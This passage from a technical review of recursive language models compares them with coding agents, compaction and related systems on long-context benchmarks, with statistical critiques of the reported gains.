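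Summaries would still do badly on a longer version of OOLONG-Pairs. An ordinary summary of a list of questions might record that many are about places and name a few of the most active users, but the task requires every user who meets the condition. Conditions such as having at least two numeric-value questions are even harder. A user's two questions can fall in different rounds, so the summary has to keep a running count for everyone who might still qualify.

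A model with precise instructions could keep such a table, since even a list of 131 user IDs is short. But it would then have to write out all 8,515 pairs itself, because the compaction agent has no variable where code could build the list of pairs.

### Coding agents with the input in a file

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with the input in its prompt and again with the input in a file it could open and search. The file raised Claude Code's score from 12 to 62 on CodeQA and from 0 to 84 on BrowseComp-Plus, where many or all of the inputs were too long for the prompt. On OOLONG, where the input fit in the prompt, the gain was 7.8 points, less than one standard error. An RLM also keeps the input outside the context window, and on search tasks an ordinary file evidently provides most of the same benefit.

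OpenCode is the fairer comparison because it ran on GPT-5, the same model as the RLM's root. It scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than any version of the RLM in the paper. OpenCode runs search commands over the documents, so the claim that RLMs beat document search on every benchmark no longer holds as stated.

OpenCode's 2.7-point lead over the RLM is too small to show that it is the better system. On 150 questions, OpenCode's 94.0% is 141 right answers and the RLM's 91.3% is 137. The standard error is 1.9 points for OpenCode and 2.3 for the RLM, so for the difference it is √(1.9² + 2.3²) = 3.0 points. A 95% interval runs from the RLM being about 3 points better to OpenCode being about 9 points better, so the two are effectively tied. They are also effectively tied on CodeQA, where OpenCode leads by one question, and on OOLONG, where the RLM leads by 4 points.

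The RLM is clearly ahead only on OOLONG-Pairs, where it beats both coding agents by more than 50 points. Sub-calls can't explain most of this lead, because the RLM scored 43.9 without them. The RLM's ability to return a variable as its answer probably matters more, since a coding agent that builds the answer list in a script may still have to type it out in its reply.

Claude Code's scores are harder to interpret because it ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The RLM beat it by 7.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, about two standard errors, but the gap could come from the method, the model or both. Separating the two effects would require results for an RLM built on Opus 4.1, which the paper doesn't include.

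### The median gains and the new wording

In the May abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that RLMs outperform compaction by a median of 26% and Claude Code by a median of 13%. Both figures can be calculated from the GPT-5 scores above. Each gain is a percentage of the other system's score, so the gain over compaction on BrowseComp-Plus is 91.3 / 70.5 − 1 = 29.5%.

| RLM's relative gain over | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Median |
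|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction agent | 6.9% | 29.5% | 21.7% | 57,900% | 25.6% |
| Claude Code with a file | 0% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 792% | 12.7% |
| OpenCode with a file | −3.1% | −2.9% | 7.7% | 1,108% | 2.4% |

With four benchmarks, the median is the average of the middle two gains. This is a sensible way to handle OOLONG-Pairs, where dividing by a score of 0.1 would push the mean gain over compaction to about 14,500%. But the median is also unaffected by how bad the worst result is. If the RLM had scored zero on CodeQA, both medians in the abstract would be unchanged.

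The abstract leaves out the comparison with OpenCode, for which the same calculation gives 2.4%. Both systems in that comparison run on GPT-5, whereas the systems behind the published 13% run on different models. The 2.4% is also misleading because it suggests a slight advantage on every benchmark, when the two systems tie on three and the RLM is 53 points ahead on the fourth.

The 26% is also specific to GPT-5. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM's median gain over compaction is about 15%.

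Elsewhere the wording became more cautious between January and May. The abstract's claim that RLMs process inputs "up to two orders of magnitude" beyond the context window became "more than an order", which is accurate because the longest inputs are about 40 times GPT-5's limit. The introduction's claim that RLMs outperform "all other approaches" became "other approaches". Keeping "all" would have made the claim false, since OpenCode is ahead on BrowseComp-Plus.

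### An independent test against Codex

Two months before that revision, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) had compared RLMs with Codex, a coding agent, in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*. They put each text in a file, or each collection in a folder, and gave Codex the location and the question, with no instructions on how to process the text. Codex ran on GPT-5, and the RLM had the same set-up as in the original paper. The team drew 200 questions at random from each benchmark and used the same ones for every system.

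| Benchmark | Average input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | RLM | Codex with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | 536,000 | 59.22 | 64.38 | 71.75 |
| Oolong-Real | 385,000 | 22.45 | 23.07 | 33.73 |
| LongBench v2 | 188,000 | 61.00 | 54.00 | 61.50 |

Oolong-Synthetic includes the trec_coarse questions, but most of it comes from other datasets. Oolong-Real is the set of Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. For inputs over 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 read overlapping sections and combined its answers.

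Codex scored higher than the RLM on all three, and also on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions about Wikipedia, by 56.0 to 55.3. Its lead is more than two standard errors on Oolong-Real and about one and a half each on Oolong-Synthetic and LongBench v2. Across the four benchmarks, the lead averages about 6.5 points, or nearly three standard errors. The results favor Codex overall, though part of its advantage may come from using GPT-5 for all its reading, while the RLM sent its sub-calls to GPT-5-mini.

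Codex's methods on the Oolong questions were often crude. One task was to find which user had the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Codex wrote a script that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", checked the output, and then added patterns such as "only one". An RLM could have sent every pair to a language model, which should be more accurate. But many Oolong questions only ask which user or category has the highest count, so rough labels can still give the right answer.

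Cao and colleagues left the RLM out of their BrowseComp-Plus test because running it on all 100,000 documents would have taken too long. Codex answered 88.5% of the questions correctly without a retrieval tool, running about 15 searches per question with ordinary text-matching commands such as `grep`. The RLM's 91.3% came from a test with only 1,000 documents per question. Keyword scanning can evidently work on the full collection if the agent keeps refining its searches.

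Adding a BM25 tool lowered Codex's score to 78.5%, and adding embedding search instead lowered it to 84.0%. With either tool, Codex ran fewer searches of its own. Cao and colleagues suggest that it came to rely on an imperfect ranking, but they leave the cause open. The embedding result is less certain than the BM25 result because Codex scored one point higher with embeddings than without in a separate test of 100 questions.

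File layout also seems to matter. On the same 100 questions, Codex scored 89% with one file per document and 83% with the whole collection in a single file. With separate files, it averaged 18 searches per question instead of 31 and more often opened a specific range of lines. A 6-point difference on 100 questions could be chance, but the drop in searches is large.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses

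A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its history. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., June 2026) describes a system that combines a coding agent with an RLM's loops. The main agent inspects the file and writes a script that starts many agents in parallel. Each can read files, run code, and start further agents, down to a default limit of three levels. The agents write their results to a shared file, and the script combines them.

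In the original tests, the RLM's loop called a plain model. Here it calls a complete agent, which can, for example, check its reading against a keyword search.

Lumer and colleagues tested the system on 199 Oolong-Synthetic questions, with inputs at 13 lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It scored 81.36% with GPT-5 and 89.77% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the scores for the RLM (64.38%) and Codex (71.75%) from Cao and colleagues, and did not run an RLM themselves.

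They give a 95% interval of 11.5 to 22.0 points for their lead over the RLM, but this treats the RLM's score as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in both scores widens the interval to roughly 8 to 26 points, so the lead is still clear. Their lead over Codex is less certain, with an interval of roughly 1 to 18 points.

Lumer and colleagues credit the gain to the harness, reasoning that the model was the same. It was the same in the comparison with Codex, but only partly the same in the comparison with the RLM, because GPT-5 ran every agent in their system while GPT-5-mini answered the RLM's sub-calls. Their system also used an extra GPT-5 call to put each answer into the required format, which could have earned credit for some answers that would otherwise have scored zero.

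Lumer and colleagues' explanation for the RLM's lower score is also partly wrong. They write that the RLM could not run code in this setting, but an RLM works by running code in a REPL. Its sub-calls did lack tools of their own. It isn't clear how much tools would help with a job as small as labeling one line, and Lumer and colleagues did not test their own system without tools.

Their overall score is an average over 13 input lengths, and scores drop sharply on the longer ones. With GPT-5, the average is 93.5% over the seven lengths up to 64,000 tokens and 66.2% over the six longer ones. Many of the questions have inputs that GPT-5 could comfortably read by itself. In the original tests, an RLM consistently beat GPT-5 alone only above 16,000 tokens, and five of the 13 lengths here are at or below that.

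Lumer and colleagues also state that both versions of their system beat Codex at 4 million tokens. The GPT-5 version scored 66.7% at that length, below Codex's 71.75%, but Codex's figure is an average over all lengths, and Codex may have done much worse on the longest inputs. Scores for each system at each length would show which performs best on very long inputs.

### Context Language Models

An RLM's root model can't delete old printouts from its context window. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a system that removes this restriction. The software copies the model's current context into a file, which the model can edit with ordinary commands. Its changes and deletions then appear in the context it receives on the next turn.

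This system lets the model decide what to change in its context and when, whereas compaction follows a fixed procedure. In one run, the model wrote a loop that replaced each old search result with one line recording the query. In another, it managed a group of helper agents by keeping a scoreboard in its context. It updated the scoreboard 163 times while the context stayed at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

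Shao and colleagues ran the RLM using its released software. They tested every system on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a 32,000-token context limit. Their own system scored 59.4%, which they report as 11.4% better than the next best system. That gain is relative, so the next best system scored about 53%.

Codex-style compaction came second, followed by MEM1, which rewrites its memory at every turn. The RLM therefore came fourth at best, although it had beaten a compaction agent in the original tests.

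However, the task differed from the original tests, in which the RLM had 1,000 documents in a variable from the start. Here the systems searched the full collection with a tool that returned ten snippets at a time, so the main difficulty was managing a growing history in a small window, which an RLM isn't designed to do. Shao and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, because an RLM can keep a large input out of the window while their system manages what enters it. Their system also had some practical advantages, since turns spent editing the context didn't count toward the 100-turn limit, and it could undo the last turn and try again when a request was too long for the window.

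They also ran the RLM on ContextBench, a set of four simple tasks they designed to test how well a system manages its context. The model was GPT-5.4, again with a window of about 32,000 tokens. None of the existing methods, including the RLM, got perfect scores. However, the rules don't suit an RLM, because the input arrives as messages that go straight into the context, and answers stored only in files don't count. In one task, the model has to keep certain lines word for word in its context until the end, whereas an RLM would normally store them in a variable and look them up when needed.

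Compaction also improved with training. Shao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to use each method on research questions and then tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. Its score rose from 28.8% to 42.5% with their own system and from 34.7% to 42.1% with compaction. After training, the two methods were about equally accurate, but compaction used about 60% more compute per question.

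## What recursive calls add

An RLM keeps the input outside the model as a variable and lets the model's code call other models. Coding agents that open a file already use the first technique, and they roughly matched the RLM on three of the four main benchmarks. In most tests, the recursive calls contribute less than the variable does, and their effect depends heavily on the task.

### The RLM without sub-calls

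Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of recursive calls by removing the sub-call function, a setting they call recursion depth 0. The root model can still search the input, split it and print parts of it, but it has to do all the reading itself. They also replaced the sub-call examples in the system prompt with a keyword search example, so the test changes the instructions as well as the tools.

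| Model and set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
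| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On the two search benchmarks, CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the variable accounts for nearly all of the gain at depth 1. With GPT-5, the variable raised the CodeQA score by 34 points and the BrowseComp-Plus score by 88. Sub-calls then added 4 points (two questions) on CodeQA and 3.3 points (five questions) on BrowseComp-Plus. With Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls lowered the scores by 10 points and 1.3 points, respectively. None of the four changes from sub-calls is much larger than one standard error, so the results show no clear effect of sub-calls on search.

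With GPT-5 on OOLONG, by contrast, the RLM scored 56 with sub-calls and 36 without them, which is 8 points below GPT-5 reading the file directly. The 20-point difference is about two standard errors, though the questions probably come from only two files. On OOLONG-Pairs, sub-calls added 14 points with GPT-5 and 6 with Qwen3-Coder, but with only 20 tasks, either difference could easily be due to chance.

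Zhang and colleagues conclude that the REPL is necessary for long inputs and that sub-calls strongly benefit information-dense ones. The scores support the first conclusion well, but the evidence for the second comes mostly from the one OOLONG comparison using GPT-5.

In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab made a similar comparison on eight other tests. With the newer open model Qwen3.8-27B, the RLM averaged 46.1 with sub-calls and 36.5 without them. The gain was 13 points on the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts of Oolong-Real and almost nothing on three of the other tests. The largest gain was on BrowseComp-Plus, run with all 830 questions and the full document collection, where the score rose from 34.7 to 64.8. A 30-point gain on that many questions can't be due to chance, so sub-calls may matter more for search when the collection is large.

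However, the version without sub-calls also showed the root model the full, untrimmed output of its code. A single careless search of a huge collection could therefore have filled its context window, which may account for some of the 30 points. Sub-calls made almost no difference with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which averaged 15.3 with them and 16.1 without.

### Searching and labeling

Plain code can handle most of a search. Finding "dinengdeng" in 8.3 million tokens only requires comparing strings, and the root model can then print the right article and read it. In the stew run, GPT-5 saved space in its own context window by sending the article to GPT-5-mini instead, but it could have managed without the sub-call.

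Comparing strings doesn't work nearly as well for sorting OOLONG's questions into categories. "What is a tonne?" and "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" start with the same words, but only the second asks for a number. "What two New York Yankee pitchers swapped wives and families?" asks for people without using the word "who". A language model has to read every line to label the questions reliably.

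Without sub-calls, the root model has to label the questions itself. It would have to print all 3,182 questions a few at a time, choose a label for each and type the labels back into its code. The questions alone would fill about half of GPT-5's context window. Zhang and colleagues found that the root model wrote keyword rules instead of labeling each question individually.

Keyword rules can still label a fair number of questions correctly, because words such as "where", "how many" and "stand for" indicate the category of many questions. This probably explains how the RLM scored 43.9 on OOLONG-Pairs without sub-calls. In many of those tasks, a user qualifies with just one question in the right category, so the rules don't have to recognize all of that user's questions. Ordinary code then builds the pairs.

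An RLM with sub-calls doesn't necessarily use them on the whole input. In a run that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, Qwen3-Coder had to decide whether the label "description and abstract concept" was more or less common than "numeric value" among 3,182 questions. The main loop shown labeled only the first 1,000. That turn used 382 sub-calls, although 34 would have been enough for 1,000 questions in the loop's batches of 30. The model correctly answered "less common". Labeling a third of the questions is often enough for a comparison like this, but would be unreliable for an exact count.

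The number of sub-calls a model makes poorly predicts how much they help. GPT-5 made far more sub-calls on BrowseComp-Plus than the other models did, but they raised its score by only 3.3 points.

### Greater depth

At depths 2 and 3, the root model can also pass part of the input to another complete RLM. The prompt recommends this for subtasks that need several steps and plain calls for everything else. Depth is only an upper limit, and the scores don't show how often a run reached it.

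GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose with each added level of recursion, from 43.9 at depth 0 to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. The rise from depth 0 to depth 3 is about two standard errors, and the rise from depth 1 to depth 3 is little more than one. The steady increase makes a real effect more likely, but 20 tasks are too few to establish one. From depth 1 to depth 3, GPT-5 gained about one question on BrowseComp-Plus and one on OOLONG. On CodeQA, it gained two questions at depth 2 and lost four at depth 3.

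Eight plain calls can label a file of only 32,000 tokens, so it isn't clear why three levels would help. One possible reason is that a complete RLM can check its own batch. If it receives 100 questions and produces 97 labels, its code can detect the mismatch and try again, whereas a plain call returns whatever the model wrote.

The theoretical case for recursion applies to depths much greater than 1 or 3. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models that can call themselves on subtasks, each in a fresh context. It proves that if the calls can go as deep as a problem requires, a model with a window of size S can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S. If the depth has a fixed limit, the model is no more powerful than one that periodically summarizes its work. Depths 1 and 3 are both fixed limits, so the theorem gives no reason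 to expect one to beat the other. The paper adds that recursion doesn't remove the need to get a long input into some context where a model can read it.

From recursion depth 1 to depth 2, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0, while its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.0. The rise is more certain, at over four standard errors compared with a little over two for the fall. At depth 3, the BrowseComp-Plus score was nearly unchanged at 68.7, and the OOLONG score recovered only slightly, to 32.0.

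Zhang and colleagues write that greater depth makes Qwen3-Coder worse on average, which they attribute to syntax errors. They found that its code had many more of them than GPT-5's, even in runs that ended with the right answer. When a sub-call starts another RLM, that RLM writes code too, so a run can fail in more places.

Qwen3-Coder's average declines only slightly, from about 43 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3, and the decline depends on giving each benchmark equal weight. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 of the 270 questions, and if every question counts equally, the average rises from about 46% to 54%.

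Syntax errors alone can't explain a 24-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus, because extra RLMs would add errors there too. The explanation could still be partly right if errors do more damage on some tasks than others. When a sub-RLM fails during a search, the root model can start another line of inquiry, but a failure during a count loses a whole batch of labels and makes the total wrong. An extra RLM is also more useful in a search because it can refine its own queries. The team counted syntax errors only at depth 1, so testing the explanation would require counting failed sub-RLMs at depths 2 and 3 on each benchmark.

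Training may determine whether greater depth helps. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave models four long-context tasks in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next. RLM-27B, which they had trained to work as an RLM, completed 55.2% of these chains when it worked through all four tasks in a single history. It completed 47.2% when given a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a new RLM after each answer, and 77.5% after they trained it to do this. They averaged over 2,000 chains, so these differences are reliable. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit on the DeepDive benchmark, where agents trained to call themselves succeeded on 40% of questions, compared with 24% for single agents.

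### Wang's reproduction

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested depth 2 in March, two months before Zhang and colleagues published their own depth-2 results. Wang ran their software with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 questions per condition, with one run of each.

| Set-up | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
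| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", with lower accuracy and much longer running times. The evidence for lower accuracy is weak. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek answered three fewer questions correctly at depth 2 than at depth 1, and Kimi's score did not drop. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score fell by 8 points and Kimi's by 5. With 20 questions, chance could easily explain all of these differences.

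The evidence is somewhat stronger for the comparison between the RLM and the model alone. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek alone answered all 20 questions correctly, while the depth-2 RLM running DeepSeek answered 14. If the two were equally good, all six questions they differed on would favor the same system only 3% of the time. On OOLONG, Kimi alone scored 27 points higher than the depth-1 RLM, a difference of about two standard errors.

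DeepSeek's improvement from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG with the RLM is mostly due to formatting. According to an appendix, DeepSeek had found the answers on its own but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well either system reads, although it looks like the RLM's best result and Wang presents it as confirming the original finding.

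Formatting also affected Kimi's scores. All of its RLM runs failed at first because the software couldn't find the answers among the markers around the model's reasoning. Wang fixed this, but Kimi still sometimes submitted a line of Python code as its final answer. The RLM gives models more ways to lose points for format, a disadvantage that better software could reduce.

The OOLONG inputs were also short. Wang took the first 20 questions with inputs between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens. OOLONG has 25 questions about each file, so if the dataset lists them file by file, all 20 could be about the same small file. In one published example, the model's tally includes four abbreviations and three entities, which would be consistent with a file of a few dozen lines. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage over GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens, so Wang's results may not contradict theirs.

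One failure Wang describes does seem specific to the method. On S-NIAH at depth 2, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Those are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which must have come from its training data. An RLM could make this mistake if it passed the question to a sub-call without the text, though Wang doesn't trace the cause.

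### Sub-calls or more attempts

A team at Apple asked whether recursion is the main reason RLMs work. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, developed a variant called SRLM, for self-reflective program search. It runs the same question eight times in parallel and keeps the runs that reached the most common answer. Among these, it picks one using the length of the run and the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated at each step:

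score = (sum of ln(confidence / 100) over all steps) × length in tokens

The score is never positive, and SRLM picks the run closest to zero. For example, if two runs each have three steps, one at 95% confidence and 3,000 tokens scores −462, and one at 90% confidence and 2,000 tokens scores −632. SRLM picks the first, although it uses more tokens.

As the paper defines it, this last step rarely affects the answer, because it matters only when two or more answers tie for the most votes. Otherwise, all the remaining runs agree, and SRLM amounts to a majority vote. Ties may be common on OOLONG, where eight runs could easily produce eight different counts.

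Alizadeh and colleagues tested SRLM with and without sub-calls and reran the ordinary RLM both ways. They used the original paper's two models and three of its benchmarks. The table shows how many points sub-calls added in each case.

| Benchmark and model | Original test | Apple, one run | Apple, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 | +5.9 |
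| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| OOLONG, GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 | +5.9 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two teams got opposite results for each model on whether sub-calls help or hurt. It is therefore too early to explain why sub-calls help one model and hurt the other on these tasks. The Apple team suggests that a strong model such as GPT-5 doesn't need them, but in the original test GPT-5 did slightly better with sub-calls and Qwen3-Coder slightly worse.

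OOLONG is the only benchmark where sub-calls help in all six comparisons, which fits the argument about labeling. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because GPT-5 gained 20 points from sub-calls in the original test but only 2.5 in the rerun. Most of that difference comes from its score without sub-calls, which was 36.0 in the original test and 50.5 in the rerun. Grading may also have contributed, because the Apple team had GPT-5-mini judge some of the answers and accept different wordings.

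The evidence supports the claim that recursion isn't the main source of the gains on these three benchmarks. With Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, for instance, the rerun scored 53.8 without sub-calls and 59.8 with them, compared with 20.0 for the model alone. But Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion had seemed to help GPT-5 most.

Their further claim that self-reflection can replace recursion relies on an uneven comparison. With GPT-5 on CodeQA, SRLM without sub-calls scored 74.1 and the RLM with sub-calls scored 59.5, but SRLM had eight attempts and the RLM had one. The advertised improvement of "up to 22%" also compares eight attempts with one. It refers to a gain of 22.6 percentage points, from 37.1 to 59.7, with Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus. The team describes the time budget as equal because the eight attempts run in parallel, but they still require roughly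 eight times as much computation.

### Inputs that already fit

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested on OOLONG, at lengths from 1,000 tokens into the millions, and on all of LongBench v2, which includes CodeQA. On inputs below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the model reading the text directly. This range includes very short inputs, where Zhang and colleagues had also found GPT-5 slightly ahead, so the result doesn't mean that the two systems perform equally well at 131,000 tokens.

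The RLM helped most with code and structured data and less with documents and dialogue histories. This is plausible because code and tables have clear boundaries where a program can split them, while a remark in a conversation may depend on something said much earlier. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that RLMs do well on the original benchmarks because these are mainly search tasks. That description fits CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus but not OOLONG, where most answers depend on nearly every line.

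Two later studies found larger losses on short inputs. *SEER* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with the version that Zhang and colleagues trained as an RLM, using seven question sets from the first LongBench, with texts that fit in one context window. The plain model scored 52.25 and the RLM 42.60. Many of the questions require linking facts from different passages, and *SEER* suggests that splitting a document into separate sub-calls can break those links.

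*DAR* (2026) covers tasks that require a model to apply a set of rules to a case. GPT-5.1 got 86.3% right on the Airline task when it read the rules directly and 12.5% when it worked as an RLM. Its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 11.4% on SARA-Numeric, a numerical task, but only from 70.0% to 68.3% on the related SARA-Binary. A general failure to understand the rules would probably have lowered all three scores. The RLM was limited to 10 turns and 50 sub-calls, so some runs may have ended before finishing their calculations. Both studies compare the whole RLM with direct reading, so the losses could come from the variable, the sub-calls or the way runs end.

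### Long chains of reasoning

Sub-calls could also help when the input is short but the reasoning is long, by giving each step a fresh context. In the May 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made up of smaller problems that depend on one another's answers. They used GPT-5.2 and Prime Intellect's adaptation of their RLM software.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | RLM | RLM, with hints |
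|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM gained 12 points overall, but the change varied widely by subject. Chess scores rose by 56 points and logic by 33, while mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and computer science from 40.4 to 11.0.

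The gains in chess and logic may come more from Python than from sub-calls, because a program can search through chess moves or the possible solutions to a logic puzzle. The hints list game trees and logic solvers among the things the root model should stop writing, which suggests that it had been writing them. The team doesn't report a run at depth 0, which would show how much code can do without sub-calls.

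The hints instruct the root model to "Orchestrate; don't solve." It should have a sub-call break the problem into parts and list their dependencies, then send out every part whose inputs are ready, check each answer before using it, and assemble the final answer from the stored results. With these instructions, the RLM beat GPT-5.2 on its own in every subject, so sub-calls can evidently support long reasoning when the model is given a method for dividing the work.

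But the hints amount to a detailed method written for this kind of problem. They include a warning that thinking harder in the REPL "scores ~0%", so the authors had probably seen such attempts fail. The 65.6 therefore measures what an RLM can do with expert guidance, while the 50.6 is closer to what a user would get without it.

Zhang and colleagues also gave similar hints to GPT-5.2 without an RLM. Its overall score fell from 38.7 to 28.6. They attribute the drop to the model getting confused without a REPL to keep the subproblems apart. But its mathematics score rose to 37.0, which is 5 points higher than the RLM's score with hints.

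## How results depend on the model and its training

The root model of an RLM has to write working code, choose what to search for and decide how much text to put in each sub-call. Models differ widely in how well they do this. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, the RLM scored 91.3% with GPT-5 but 44.7% with Qwen3-Coder.

### GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder

According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 makes around ten sub-calls on a simple task, while Qwen3-Coder makes hundreds or thousands on the same task. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls in the runs it got right. GPT-5 also tends to write one block of code and look at the result before writing the next, while Qwen3-Coder often writes several blocks in a single turn.

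The team wrote the prompt, including its worked examples, for GPT-5. With the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a sub-call for everything, which led to thousands of calls on basic tasks. The team therefore added a warning that sub-calls are expensive and an instruction to put around 200,000 characters in each.

The example in the warning doesn't match this advice. It splits 1,000 lines into groups of five, making 200 calls, but five OOLONG lines are only about 500 characters. For a file of 3,182 questions, following the advice would take two calls and following the example would take 637. Qwen3-Coder averaged 500 calls, which is much closer to the example. It may have copied the example and ignored the advice, though the average covers many different tasks.

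The RLM scored 56.5 on OOLONG with GPT-5 and 48.0 with Qwen3-Coder. These scores don't show the higher accuracy expected from labeling a few lines at a time instead of hundreds. The difference could be chance, or GPT-5-mini, which answered GPT-5's sub-calls, could be better at labeling.

### Weaker coders and thinking models

Zhang and colleagues report that small models such as Qwen3-8B struggled as RLMs because they weren't good enough at coding.

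Thinking models had a different problem, because the long reasoning they write before replying counts toward the maximum length of a reply. In several runs, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a thinking model from Alibaba, reached this limit before finishing its reply. Its OOLONG score still rose from 30% to 38% when it worked as an RLM. The team blames the token limit for this gain being smaller than with other models, but Qwen3-Coder gained 12 points, and the four-point difference is only two answers out of 50.

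In their November 2026 paper, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab found a sharper contrast between two models on eight difficult long-context benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 when it read the input directly and 46.1 as an RLM. The older and weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 22.6 when it read the input directly and 15.3 as an RLM. If we exclude the full BrowseComp-Plus collection, which is far too long for either model to read, the RLM raises the stronger model's average by 8.6 points and lowers the weaker model's by the same amount.

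Even the stronger model was not naturally suited to working as an RLM. A third of its runs reached the 40-turn limit, and fewer than half included any sub-calls.

### RLM-Qwen3-8B

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix these problems by training Qwen3-8B to imitate Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and collected 2,250 runs. They then removed the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072.

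They then split each run into turns. Each training example paired the root model's full context at that turn with its output. The team dropped turns that were too long for Qwen3-8B's context window and used a script to fix common formatting mistakes. Training took 300 steps and 48 H100 hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia H100 chip for two days. They trained only on the root model's turns, because a sub-call is an ordinary request that Qwen3-8B could already handle.

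| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B as an RLM, before training | 26.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| RLM-Qwen3-8B (after training) | 32.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM with GPT-5 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

All four scores rose, but only the gain on BrowseComp-Plus is clearly more than chance. The model's correct answers there rose from 3 to 21 out of 150, a difference of nearly four standard errors. The gains on CodeQA and OOLONG are within one standard error, and the gain on OOLONG-Pairs is tiny.

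In the January 2026 abstract, the team reports that RLM-Qwen3-8B outperforms "the underlying Qwen3-8B model by 28.3% on average". That figure is the median of four relative gains (23%, 600%, 33% and 21%); their mean is 169%. The baseline is Qwen3-8B working as an RLM, not the model alone.

According to the same abstract, the trained model "approaches the quality of vanilla GPT-5" on three tasks. It scored higher than GPT-5 alone on three of the four tasks, but so did Qwen3-8B as an RLM before training. GPT-5 was at a severe disadvantage on those three tasks because either the input was often too long to fit in its context window or the answer was too long for it to output. RLM-Qwen3-8B's 32% on CodeQA is only about one standard error above guessing.

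GPT-5 leads by 12 points on OOLONG, the only one of the four benchmarks where it could read every input and give a short answer. The phrase is therefore misleading as a description of quality. The results show that a small model with the right software can make some progress on inputs that GPT-5 can't process by itself.

### From two needles to eight

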